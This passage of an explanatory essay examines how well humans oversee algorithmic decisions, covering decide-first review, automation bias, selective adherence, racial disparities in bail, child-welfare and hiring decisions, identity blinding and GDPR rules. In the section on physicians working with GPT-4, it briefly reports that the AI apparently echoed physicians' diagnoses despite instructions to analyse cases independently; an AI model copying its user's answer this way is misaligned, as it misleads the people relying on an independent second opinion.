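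A second caseworker could prevent most of this harm by reading every refusal in the test, without seeing the flag, before the letter goes out. At the refusal rates above, the caseworker would read 55 files, which would take about 14 hours. The first decision would still count towards the flip rate, but the claimant would receive the second.

Secrecy is harder to limit, because caseworkers who know that the office randomises some flags have a reason to trust all flags less. If the software is right 95% of the time and chance set 20% of the flags, the share of correct flags would fall to 86%, and a sensible caseworker would rely on them less. If chance set only 2%, the share would be about 94%. The office can therefore tell staff that it runs such tests without much affecting what it measures, provided that it randomises few flags.

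## Whether deciding first makes reviewers more independent or more accurate

An office can randomise both when caseworkers see the flag and what it recommends. It would assign half the caseworkers to see the software's output first and half to decide first, then compare how often final decisions follow the software and how often they are right. Reviewers can become more independent but less accurate, or the reverse.

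Suppose that deciding first makes caseworkers less willing to adopt the software's answer when it differs from their own, by the same amount whether the software is right or wrong. Let *δ* be that reduction, *h* the caseworker's accuracy alone and *a* the software's accuracy. Each time a caseworker keeps an answer they would otherwise have dropped, the office gains a correct decision if only the caseworker was right and loses one if only the software was right, so

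$$\text{change in accuracy} = \delta\,[\,P(\text{only caseworker right}) - P(\text{only software right})\,] = \delta\,(h - a)$$

The last step works because claims that both get right add equally to *h* and *a*, so they cancel out. In the invented office, where *h* is 90% and *a* is 95%, a 20-point reduction in copying would lower accuracy by 1 point. If an update cut the software's accuracy to 80%, the same reduction would raise accuracy by 2 points.

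Deciding first can still improve decisions when the software is better than the caseworker, but only if caseworkers become more selective about when they follow it. In this office, the software and the caseworker disagree on 140 of every 1,000 claims, and the software is right in 95 of those cases and the caseworker in 45. For decisions to improve, the share of wrong outputs that caseworkers copy would therefore have to fall by more than twice as much as the share of right ones.

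### The first experiments on order

Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online participants to forecast how criminal defendants and loan applicants would behave, and compared several ways of showing them an algorithm's forecast. Having participants make their own forecast first, then update it after seeing the algorithm's, was among the more accurate methods.

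Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied this format as one kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before they can accept a machine's answer. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. An office that adopted such a design could expect complaints, and the design might help its most diligent caseworkers more than those most likely to rubber-stamp.

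In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists reading animal X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They also found the advice less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This drop in agreement is close to the uniform reduction in the formula, where more independence improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI.

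### More deference, similar accuracy

Larger experiments have since found little effect of order on accuracy. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. One group decided before seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing it. The other group saw the AI's answer from the start and decided again after it disappeared. Because everyone decided twice, a second chance to think could not alone explain a difference between the groups.

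The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The 95% interval rules out an effect of more than about 3 points for the public, but for the physicians it extends to about 9 points, so a sizeable effect remains possible.

Seeing the AI's answer first may have made people defer to it more. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were correct only on images the AI also got right. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI's answer came first, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other differences between participants. Among the physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in those who also read an explanation by a language model. But the physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so this increase amounts to roughly four people. Columbia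 DBMI quotes Xu describing the tendency to defer as a form of automation bias visible "even among physicians".

The measure of deference is also crude. The AI was wrong on only two of the 12 images each member of the public saw. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time, about the public's average without help, would get both of those images wrong 9% of the time and count as deferential. The problem is much worse for the physicians. Without the AI, they gave the right disease as their top diagnosis in only 11.5% of cases, so a physician who ignored the AI would usually still count as deferential. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two orders fair, but we can't tell from this measure which individuals copied the AI.

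The study's finding that wrong advice barely reduced the physicians' accuracy is also less reassuring because their accuracy started low and had little room to fall.

In another trial, physicians worked with an AI that was at least as good as they were. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could consult it from the start. The other group first wrote down their answers using conventional resources such as Google, then gave those answers to the AI, read its analysis and revised their answers.

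In one trial, physicians who started with the AI scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The AI's advice contained no planted errors, so the trial can't show whether answering first would have helped physicians resist bad advice.

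The physicians who answered first were still willing to change their answers after they saw the AI's analysis, and their overall score rose from 75% to 82%. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Answering first added about a minute per case to a baseline of ten and a half minutes, though this difference could also be due to chance. The difference grew to a minute and a half and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

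The AI may have copied the physicians, too, even though it was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges in which the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with only 3% when the AI went first. When a physician answers first and the AI agrees, the AI may therefore be repeating the physician's answer. Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask vendors to show that the physician and the AI each record an impression before either sees the other's. Benefits software that computes its flag before the caseworker opens the file already meets this condition, but a chatbot that reads the caseworker's notes does not.

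*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of people working with AI in health care. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other. This comparison does not settle whether clinicians should see the AI's output with the case or only after deciding, because those who decide first also end up considering both.

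### When the AI gets worse

According to the formula, deciding first should help most when the AI is less accurate than the reviewer. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, tested this with heart sounds. Its 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the study was 90% on the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% on the next three sets of ten.

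Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others listened, classified the recording and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their classification. The researchers expected the second group to catch more of the AI's mistakes.

Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Over the last ten recordings, those who decided first averaged 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the experiment, in the opposite direction from the one the researchers had predicted. But with 24 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap over the last ten recordings is about 14 points either way, so it is weak evidence that deciding first did harm, and better evidence that it gave no large protection.

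The first answers were accurate enough to have provided that protection. Their accuracy did not fall significantly as the AI deteriorated, yet the participants' final answers were less accurate than their first ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of first answers to the last ten recordings were right. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, every correct first answer contradicted the AI. A drop to 52% in the final answers would mean that participants abandoned, on net, about a third of their correct answers.

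Participants seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell over the experiment, although those answers did not get worse, and it fell faster than their trust in the AI. The AI's reported accuracy of 96% may have convinced them that they were wrong when they disagreed with it. Even when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only a third of those who decided first said it had become less reliable, compared with 42% of the others.

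Some features of the experiment limit what it can show about a real malfunction. The AI's decline always came in the same order and was far steeper than most failures would be. In the last ten trials, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. This mismatch may have confused people rather than warned them, and may have affected the two groups differently.

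Even at the start, the participants' final answers were 81% accurate, worse than the AI's 90%. The researchers distinguish two standards for successful oversight. The stricter one is that people using the AI do better than the AI alone, and the more lenient one is that they do no worse than people would without it. Participants failed the stricter standard on the first ten recordings and the more lenient one on the other 30.

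Deciding first may still preserve skills, as the researchers suggest, because reviewers keep practising. But practice alone may not be enough to build them. Bihorac describes an experiment with Chinese medical students, 389 of whom were included in the analysis. A week after losing access to their AI tools, 24.6% of those who had started with an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked alone. The test used only one case, and the students were still learning, but the result suggests that a useful prompt before the answer may help more than a blank field for the reviewer's decision.

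### What people miss without the AI's findings

Hiding the output also removes its help in finding faults. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company reviews AI-generated product video adverts. AI checks flag possible defects, such as a misplaced suitcase wheel or garbled writing on a label, and reviewers accept or reject each finding and add their own. On 60 adverts, reviewers who saw the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later assessed the same adverts with the findings hidden marked it as wrong in 26% of scenes on average.

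One reviewer did both, two weeks apart, and marked defects in 57% of scenes when shown the findings and 19% when not. Remembering the findings would have raised the 19% figure, so their effect may be larger than these numbers suggest. But the company did not randomise the order or the reviewers, and nobody established which scenes contained defects. The extra marks could be real defects that reviewers had overlooked, or false ones that they had copied from the findings.

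There is some evidence for each explanation. Reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about products, although only 46% of the AI's product flags were correct in a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the flags. This suggests that reviewers copied the AI, but the adverts they reviewed probably contained more defects than the separate set, so more of the findings may have been correct. Reviewers also rejected 153 of the 187 findings about mispronounced words. They could check those by listening, whereas a slightly wrong pocket on a pair of trousers is harder to judge.

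Attention also seems to have mattered, as someone who works through many cases alone may get tired or bored. One reviewer worked both with and without the findings visible. With them hidden, this reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts and 12% in the last 20, while the typical time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With them visible, the reviewer's rate stayed between 50% and 61%.

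### Holding back the warning

Germany's PRAIM study of breast cancer screening, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), tested a compromise in ordinary clinical work. It followed more than 460,000 women at 12 sites, where two radiologists normally read each woman's scans independently. In the AI group, at least one of the two used software with a "safety net". If the software rated a scan highly suspicious, it showed a warning only after the radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. The warning marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

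This is what happened among the 260,739 women in the AI group:

| | Women | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of the group |
| Radiologist disagreed, so the warning appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 | 48% |
| Clinic called the woman back for tests | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 | 38% |

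About one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and these cancers made up 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed them. Some might have been found anyway, since another radiologist also read each scan, but the radiologist who saw the warning had already judged the scan unsuspicious.

Radiologists rejected just over half of the warnings, so they were not accepting them automatically. Whether they rejected the right ones is unknown, because most women whose radiologists dismissed a warning had no further tests, and any missed cancers would appear only over the next two or three years. The data also can't show how many of the 204 cancers would never have caused harm.

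The software tagged 59% of the group's scans as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag before they opened a scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a warning. They still found 20 cancers among the tagged scans. PRAIM was therefore output-first for scans tagged "normal" and decide-first for scans that triggered a warning. A missing tag was only a weak sign that the AI had rated a scan as suspicious, because fewer than 4% of untagged scans were highly suspicious.

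After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.7 in the control group, and called back slightly fewer women. However, radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it for scans tagged normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The researchers adjusted for this, but random assignment would have been more convincing. No group saw the warnings from the start, so the study can't show how much delaying them contributed. The MASAI trial also found more cancers, and its radiologists could see the AI's marks while reading the scans.

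A benefits office could use the same design to protect claimants from wrongful refusals. The software would warn a caseworker only when they were about to refuse a claim it would approve. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 claims deserve payment, and the caseworker and the software are 90% and 95% accurate on both kinds of claim, with unrelated errors. The caseworker would wrongly refuse 90 claims, and the software would flag about 85 of them. It would also flag four or five of the caseworker's 90 correct refusals. Of the 90 warnings in total, 95% would be justified, and the caseworker could reread all 90 files in less than 23 hours at 15 minutes each.

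The warnings would be so reliable partly because most claims should be paid. Cancer is rare, so most warnings in PRAIM did not lead to a diagnosis. An office that instead warned caseworkers when they were about to pay a claim would get many more false warnings. With the same figures, the software would flag 40 or 41 correct payments and only nine or ten mistaken ones.

### Why the results conflict

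Some of the disagreement comes from comparing an AI that is better than its reviewers with one that is worse. GPT-4 scored at least as well as the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial, and the skin-image AI was right on 83% of the public's images, compared with 70% for the public alone. Anyone who followed these systems less would lose more good advice than bad, which can explain why deciding first did not improve accuracy there. It can't explain the heart-sound result, where the AI was worse than its reviewers for most of the experiment. The formula predicts a gain only if deciding first reduces copying, which it apparently did not do over the last ten recordings.

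The difficulty of checking an answer also matters. Beck and colleagues studied dependent verification, a survey-research term for checking a suggested answer that is already in view. All of their online participants saw the AI's figure from the start, so the experiment did not vary the order, but it did vary the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could not recognise without understanding the rules for reporting emissions. A person who lacks that understanding won't gain it by answering first. They will record a guess and have little reason to defend it when the AI disagrees.

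In Xu and colleagues' experiment, deferential members of the public had been right 66% of the time before they saw the AI's answer, compared with 73% for the others. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu's conclusion that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most likely to be misled. Part of this pattern comes from how deference was defined, because less skilled people are wrong more often on cases the AI gets wrong, whether or not they copy its answer.

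In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitude to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of its correct figures. Making the AI's first three answers all right or all wrong had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven, and neither did a bonus for the most accurate participants. Sceptics already check the AI's answers, so deciding first might help them little and help enthusiasts a great deal. This is a guess, because none of these experiments assigned order separately to sceptics and enthusiasts on the same task.

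What happens to the first answer may matter more than any of this. Participants in the experiments on physicians could freely replace their first answers. Linear Sequential Unmasking limits and documents changes, and in blind review a third person sees both answers. Zewe reports a suggestion that AI tools ask for the user's hypothesis first and then point out other conditions to consider, and Bihorac notes similar advice from W. Michael Brode in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The heart-sound experiment suggests that asking for an answer first is not enough if people then abandon good answers.

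Even if reviewers later defer to the AI, a rise in disagreements between their first answers and its output can expose a failing system, as in the benefits office after a bad update. If, as assumed earlier, the heart-sound participants' first answers were 80% right throughout and their errors were initially unrelated to the AI's, they would have disagreed with the AI on about 26% of the first ten recordings and 80% of the last ten. Yet only three of the 24 people in that group reported noticing the AI's decline without prompting.

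## Whether human review reduces or adds unequal treatment of groups

An office that gets 95% of claims right could still make most of its mistakes on claimants from one ethnic group. Human review might correct an algorithm's bias, pass it on, or add bias where the algorithm had none.

Reviewers can add bias through selective adherence, which means following an output more readily when it matches a stereotype. Suppose the benefits software flags 100 of every 1,000 claims in each of two ethnic groups, and 40 of the flags are wrong in each group. Caseworkers accept all the correct flags, but they more readily believe a wrong flag when the claimant is from group B:

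| Per 1,000 claims | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong flags that caseworkers reject | 30 | 10 |
| Wrongful refusals after review | 10 | 30 |

The caseworkers have made the office more accurate by halving the number of wrongful refusals, from 80 to 40. But claimants in group B are now three times as likely as those in group A to lose a payment they deserve, although the software treated both groups alike. A manager who saw only the overall override rate, 20% of flags, could not detect this disparity.

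The office can test for selective adherence by extending the coin-toss experiment to randomize the claimant's name as well as the flag. It would give caseworkers the same closed claims and compare the flip rates for the two sets of names. The test needs a large sample, because even with 400 claims for each flip rate, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points.

### Early evidence of uneven overrides

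The term "selective adherence" comes from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch experiments, in which participants relied more on a teacher's low score when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name. Their paper, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), also reports two null results. Participants were no more selective with an algorithm's score than with a human expert's, and the pattern did not appear among the civil servants in the third experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal.

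Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, looked for a similar pattern in predictions about criminal defendants. They asked 554 online participants to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each participant read 25 profiles that included the defendant's race. A control group saw only the profiles, while the treatment group also saw a risk score that did not use race. The researchers compared the two groups' average estimates to measure the score's influence, or how far it pulled estimates towards it. The weight of advice is a similar measure for one person.

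Scores higher than participants' own estimates had 25.9% more influence when the defendant was Black. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score for Black defendants than for white ones. So bias appeared both when people followed the score and when they departed from it. Their opinions of the score's fairness were unrelated to its actual fairness, which suggests that asking reviewers whether a tool seems biased would reveal little. The participants were members of the public estimating risks, though, and a judge might behave differently.

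In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. According to the Minneapolis Fed, scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Low and moderate scores came with a recommendation not to require cash bail. The economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson told The Intercept in 2020 that judges had read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants.

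Some of the difference arose between counties. Kazim and Tomlinson explain that judges in counties with more white residents were more receptive to the recommendations. White defendants would therefore have benefited more statewide even if each judge had treated Black and white defendants alike. But Albright also found that individual judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Not every such override was discriminatory, because two defendants with the same score can differ in ways that a judge can see but the score doesn't include.

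Albright argues that recommendations influence judges because following one partly protects a judge from the consequences of a visible mistake. Lenient recommendations made lenient bail about 50% more common. If judges use that protection less often for Black defendants, a recommendation meant to reduce cash bail will help white defendants more. It is less clear how much this changed statewide outcomes, because Green and Chen cite an earlier analysis that found no effect on racial disparities in Kentucky.

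### When child-protection staff narrowed the gap

The best-known evidence that reviewers can reduce an algorithm's disparities comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff see a risk score before deciding which reports to investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported in 2022 that staff had narrowed the racial gap the tool would have produced alone. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations:

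| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The disparity in staff decisions made with the tool was much smaller than it would have been under full automation, which the county had not adopted, but only slightly smaller than before the county introduced the tool. How much review reduced the disparity therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with.

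The calculated figures assume that the county would investigate every child the tool rated high risk and no others. That rule would have led to more investigations overall, which could widen the gap in percentage points. But the relative gap would also have been wider, with Black children 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 16% when staff made the decisions.

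A narrower gap does not prove that staff recognised bias and corrected it. Random overrides also pull groups together. If staff reversed a share *e* of the tool's decisions by chance, the new gap would be

$$\text{gap after review} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{gap before review}$$

With *e* at 30%, the 17.9-point gap would shrink to 7.2 points, almost exactly the gap Stapleton and colleagues found. Accuracy doesn't clearly distinguish staff decisions from random reversals either. Measured against the outcomes the tool was built to predict, staff were right for 50.4% of children, while the tool alone would have been right for 48.4% and random reversals for 49.4%. The original analysis found the tool more accurate than staff, but Stapleton and colleagues now think the data don't clearly show which is better.

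Other evidence makes random overrides an unlikely explanation. When a fault made the Allegheny tool show wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, so they were using information about the families. But that finding concerns errors in general and doesn't show that staff set out to treat Black and white families more equally.

A randomised trial in another American county found the opposite effect, with the algorithm limiting unequal treatment by staff. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose families had been reported to child protection. For a random selection of families, the teams deciding whom to investigate could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care. They did so in at least 73% of those decisions.

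Without the score, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children with similar risk. When teams had the score, the two rates were similar. Grimon and Mills suggest that staff used a low score as a reference point in place of a stereotype. They detected no increase in harm to the Black children whom teams no longer investigated, but the sample was too small to rule one out. It included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

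Across all children, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% when teams had the score, although chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. Health gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, but in the February 2026 version of the paper these reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version had called them highly significant, which the researchers traced to a mistake in how they had used their statistics software.

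The trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimated that the algorithm alone would probably have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than teams using the score carried out. On these estimates, the teams' review prevented some investigations of these families, and access to the score moderated how the teams treated Black families. The teams had advantages that a lone caseworker lacks. About five people discussed each report, they had the caller's account as well as the family's history, and they knew that the score reflected only the history.

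### Passing on an algorithm's bias

Human review can produce unequal results even when reviewers are not prejudiced. Suppose the benefits software wrongly flags 40 claims per 1,000 in group A and 80 in group B, and caseworkers catch half the errors in each group. Wrongful refusals fall to 20 per 1,000 in group A and 40 in group B, so group B still has twice as many. To close the gap, caseworkers would have to catch a larger share of the errors in group B.

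The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals resist advice they know to be discriminatory. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had performed well.

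One group of professionals decided without AI. A second saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two AIs to the same extent. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. In the Commission's own account, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

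The evidence for selective adherence in this experiment is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. Gaudeul and colleagues write that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more when its recommendations matched them. Participants who said they preferred men or Germans did choose them more often, but this link was just as strong among those who had no AI, so the AI did not change how much people followed their own preferences.

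These professionals did not follow the AI closely. They chose the applicant it favoured only about 55% of the time, even when its grades differed by two steps. An experiment at the University of Washington found far more deference. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 online participants to shortlist three of five male candidates for a job. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had matched the four serious candidates for quality, so anyone who chose three of them had to favour one group. They varied which group the simulated AI recommended:

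| AI recommendations | Favoured white candidates, high-status jobs | Favoured white candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Usually white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Usually the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always the other group | 9% | 14% |

Switching the AI from always recommending one group to always recommending the other produced a flip rate of 81 points for high-status jobs and 71 points for low-status ones. There was almost no selective adherence. For high-status jobs, people followed the AI about as often when it contradicted the stereotype of white success as when it matched it. Even participants who rated the recommendations poor changed their choices substantially in some conditions.

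The matched candidates help explain these high figures. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés, and the best four had no important differences, so a participant could reasonably use the AI as a tiebreaker. Recruiters who saw clear differences between candidates might resist it more, as the Italian and German professionals did. But recruiters often have to choose between similar candidates, and using a tiebreaker that always favors the same group is still discrimination.

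Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures related to status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took the test were up to 13 points more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. For Asian candidates, the change came from participants choosing them less often for low-status jobs, which may not benefit those candidates.

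### Harsh errors and lenient ones

If an algorithm is unfairly harsh to one group, whether human review helps that group depends on how well reviewers correct harshness in particular. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, supposedly by either a colleague or an AI. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out whether the exercise deserved 8, making the mark too harsh, or 2, making it too lenient. They then gave their own mark.

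The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the correct one, on average:

| | Labelled as a colleague's mark | Labelled as an AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh by 3 points | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Mark too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The difference was 0.2 points in the raw averages and 0.3 after adjustment for teachers' characteristics. The 22% increase reported in the paper's abstract comes from the adjusted figure. The AI label made no significant difference to how much teachers corrected the lenient mark. Teachers ended up further from the right answer when the mark was too lenient than when it was too harsh, whoever had supposedly given it, so they were not generally more tolerant of harsh marks.

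Goulas and colleagues call the distance from the correct mark the "grading fairness gap", but their experiment did not compare groups of students. It is relevant to unequal treatment only if an AI's harsh errors affect some students more than others. In that case, teachers would remove about half of each error, leaving slightly more than if a colleague had made the same mistake. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* lists the effect of AI on teachers' own biases as a topic for later research.

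The paper's explanation is that strictness makes an AI seem competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh, so it is hard to see how greater respect for the AI could account for the result. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, and may have adjusted their opinions to fit the marks they had just given.

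### Hiding who the person is

Identity blinding tackles the reviewer's own bias by removing the details that trigger it. It leaves the algorithm's bias alone unless the office also hides the output:

| | Reviewer sees the output | Reviewer does not see the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer sees identity** | Bias can come from the algorithm and the reviewer | Bias can come from the reviewer |
| **Identity hidden** | Bias can come from the algorithm | Bias can come from remaining clues in the file |

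The Joint Research Centre experiment shows why hiding identity only from the algorithm is not enough to prevent unequal treatment. The fair AI did not use nationality, but the professionals could see it and still favoured Germans.

American prosecutors have tried identity blinding when deciding whether to charge a suspect. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes software that redacts police reports before a prosecutor reads them. It replaces explicit mentions of race, physical descriptions such as hair and eye colour, people's names, and places that could suggest race with neutral labels. A named person becomes "Suspect 1" throughout the report, for example, so the prosecutor can still follow who did what. The software does not recommend whether to charge.

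The researchers introduced race-blind charging at a large district attorney's office. People who read the redacted reports had difficulty guessing the suspect's race. Charging rates hardly changed, but the researchers had found little sign of unequal treatment in the office's charging beforehand. The pilot therefore shows that race-blind charging is practical, but not how much it would help in an office where prosecutors do discriminate.

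A California law passed in 2022 has required race-blind charging since January 2025, except in some cases, such as homicides and hate crimes. A prosecutor first reads a redacted file and decides only whether the case deserves a charge. A second review of the full file settles the specific charges. If the second review reverses the first, the prosecutor must record why.

This works like decide-first review, except that it initially hides race instead of an algorithm's output. It has the same weakness, because prosecutors make the final decision after seeing the hidden information. It also leaves a record, as decide-first review does. If prosecutors reverse "don't charge" to "charge" more often for Black suspects than for white ones, a supervisor can find the pattern and read the reasons. Neither review can undo bias in whom the police arrested or what they chose to write down.

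Redaction also leaves proxies, details that reveal group membership indirectly. The résumés in Wilson and colleagues' experiment signalled race through names and membership of organisations such as a Black student union or a Mexican American heritage club. An employer who deleted only the names would leave these memberships visible, but deleting them too would remove evidence of leadership, since the candidates had held office in the organisations. In a benefits file, a claimant's address, employer or payments to relatives abroad might reveal their origin, but a caseworker needs some of these details to decide the claim.

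Hiding the wrong detail can make discrimination worse. Green and Chen cite research on "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. The rules were meant to help Black applicants, but employers who could no longer see a record relied on stereotypes and overestimated how many Black applicants had one. An office that hides a sensitive fact while leaving race visible may get the same result.

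A reviewer who can't see group membership also can't notice that an output is biased against a group. If the software treats money from relatives abroad as undeclared income, and most of the people it wrongly flags belong to one migrant community, a caseworker who sees names might notice the connection after a dozen such claims. A caseworker who sees only "Claimant 1" would have to recognise it from the payments themselves. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the candidates were equally good, so participants with no clues to race could not have told that a recommendation was biased.

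The office can hide identity from caseworkers and still give it to a separate audit team, which can compare the software's errors by group. If a panel has established the right answers for 1,000 claims from each group, and the software wrongly flagged 4% in one group and 8% in the other, the difference is too large to be due to chance. Even if all 150 claims a caseworker handles in a week came from one group, the caseworker would see only about six wrong flags at the lower rate or twelve at the higher, and would have to read the files to know which flags were wrong. The audit team also needs to compare caseworkers' overrides by group, because caseworkers may still respond to clues that the redaction missed.

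## What regulators and courts accept as proof of real review

A benefits office that audits its caseworkers may still have to convince a court or a regulator that a person really reviewed a claim. It could show that caseworkers had what they needed for review: the authority to reject an algorithm's flag, the competence to judge it and the time to read the file. Or it could show measured performance, such as the share of planted errors caseworkers caught or how much the flag changed their decisions.

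The law has mostly required conditions for review, for good reasons. An office can arrange them before it decides its first claim, and an employer with two recruiters can meet them without running an experiment. Data-protection law also concerns individual decisions about people. Even if an office's caseworkers catch 75% of planted errors, a claimant still doesn't know whether anyone opened the letter from their employer. But reviewers can work under all the required conditions and still fail to review. The students in Skitka's simulator had accurate gauges but still followed most of the wrong prompts.

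### What changes if nobody really reviewed the claim

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a benefit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to data about health, ethnicity and similar matters.

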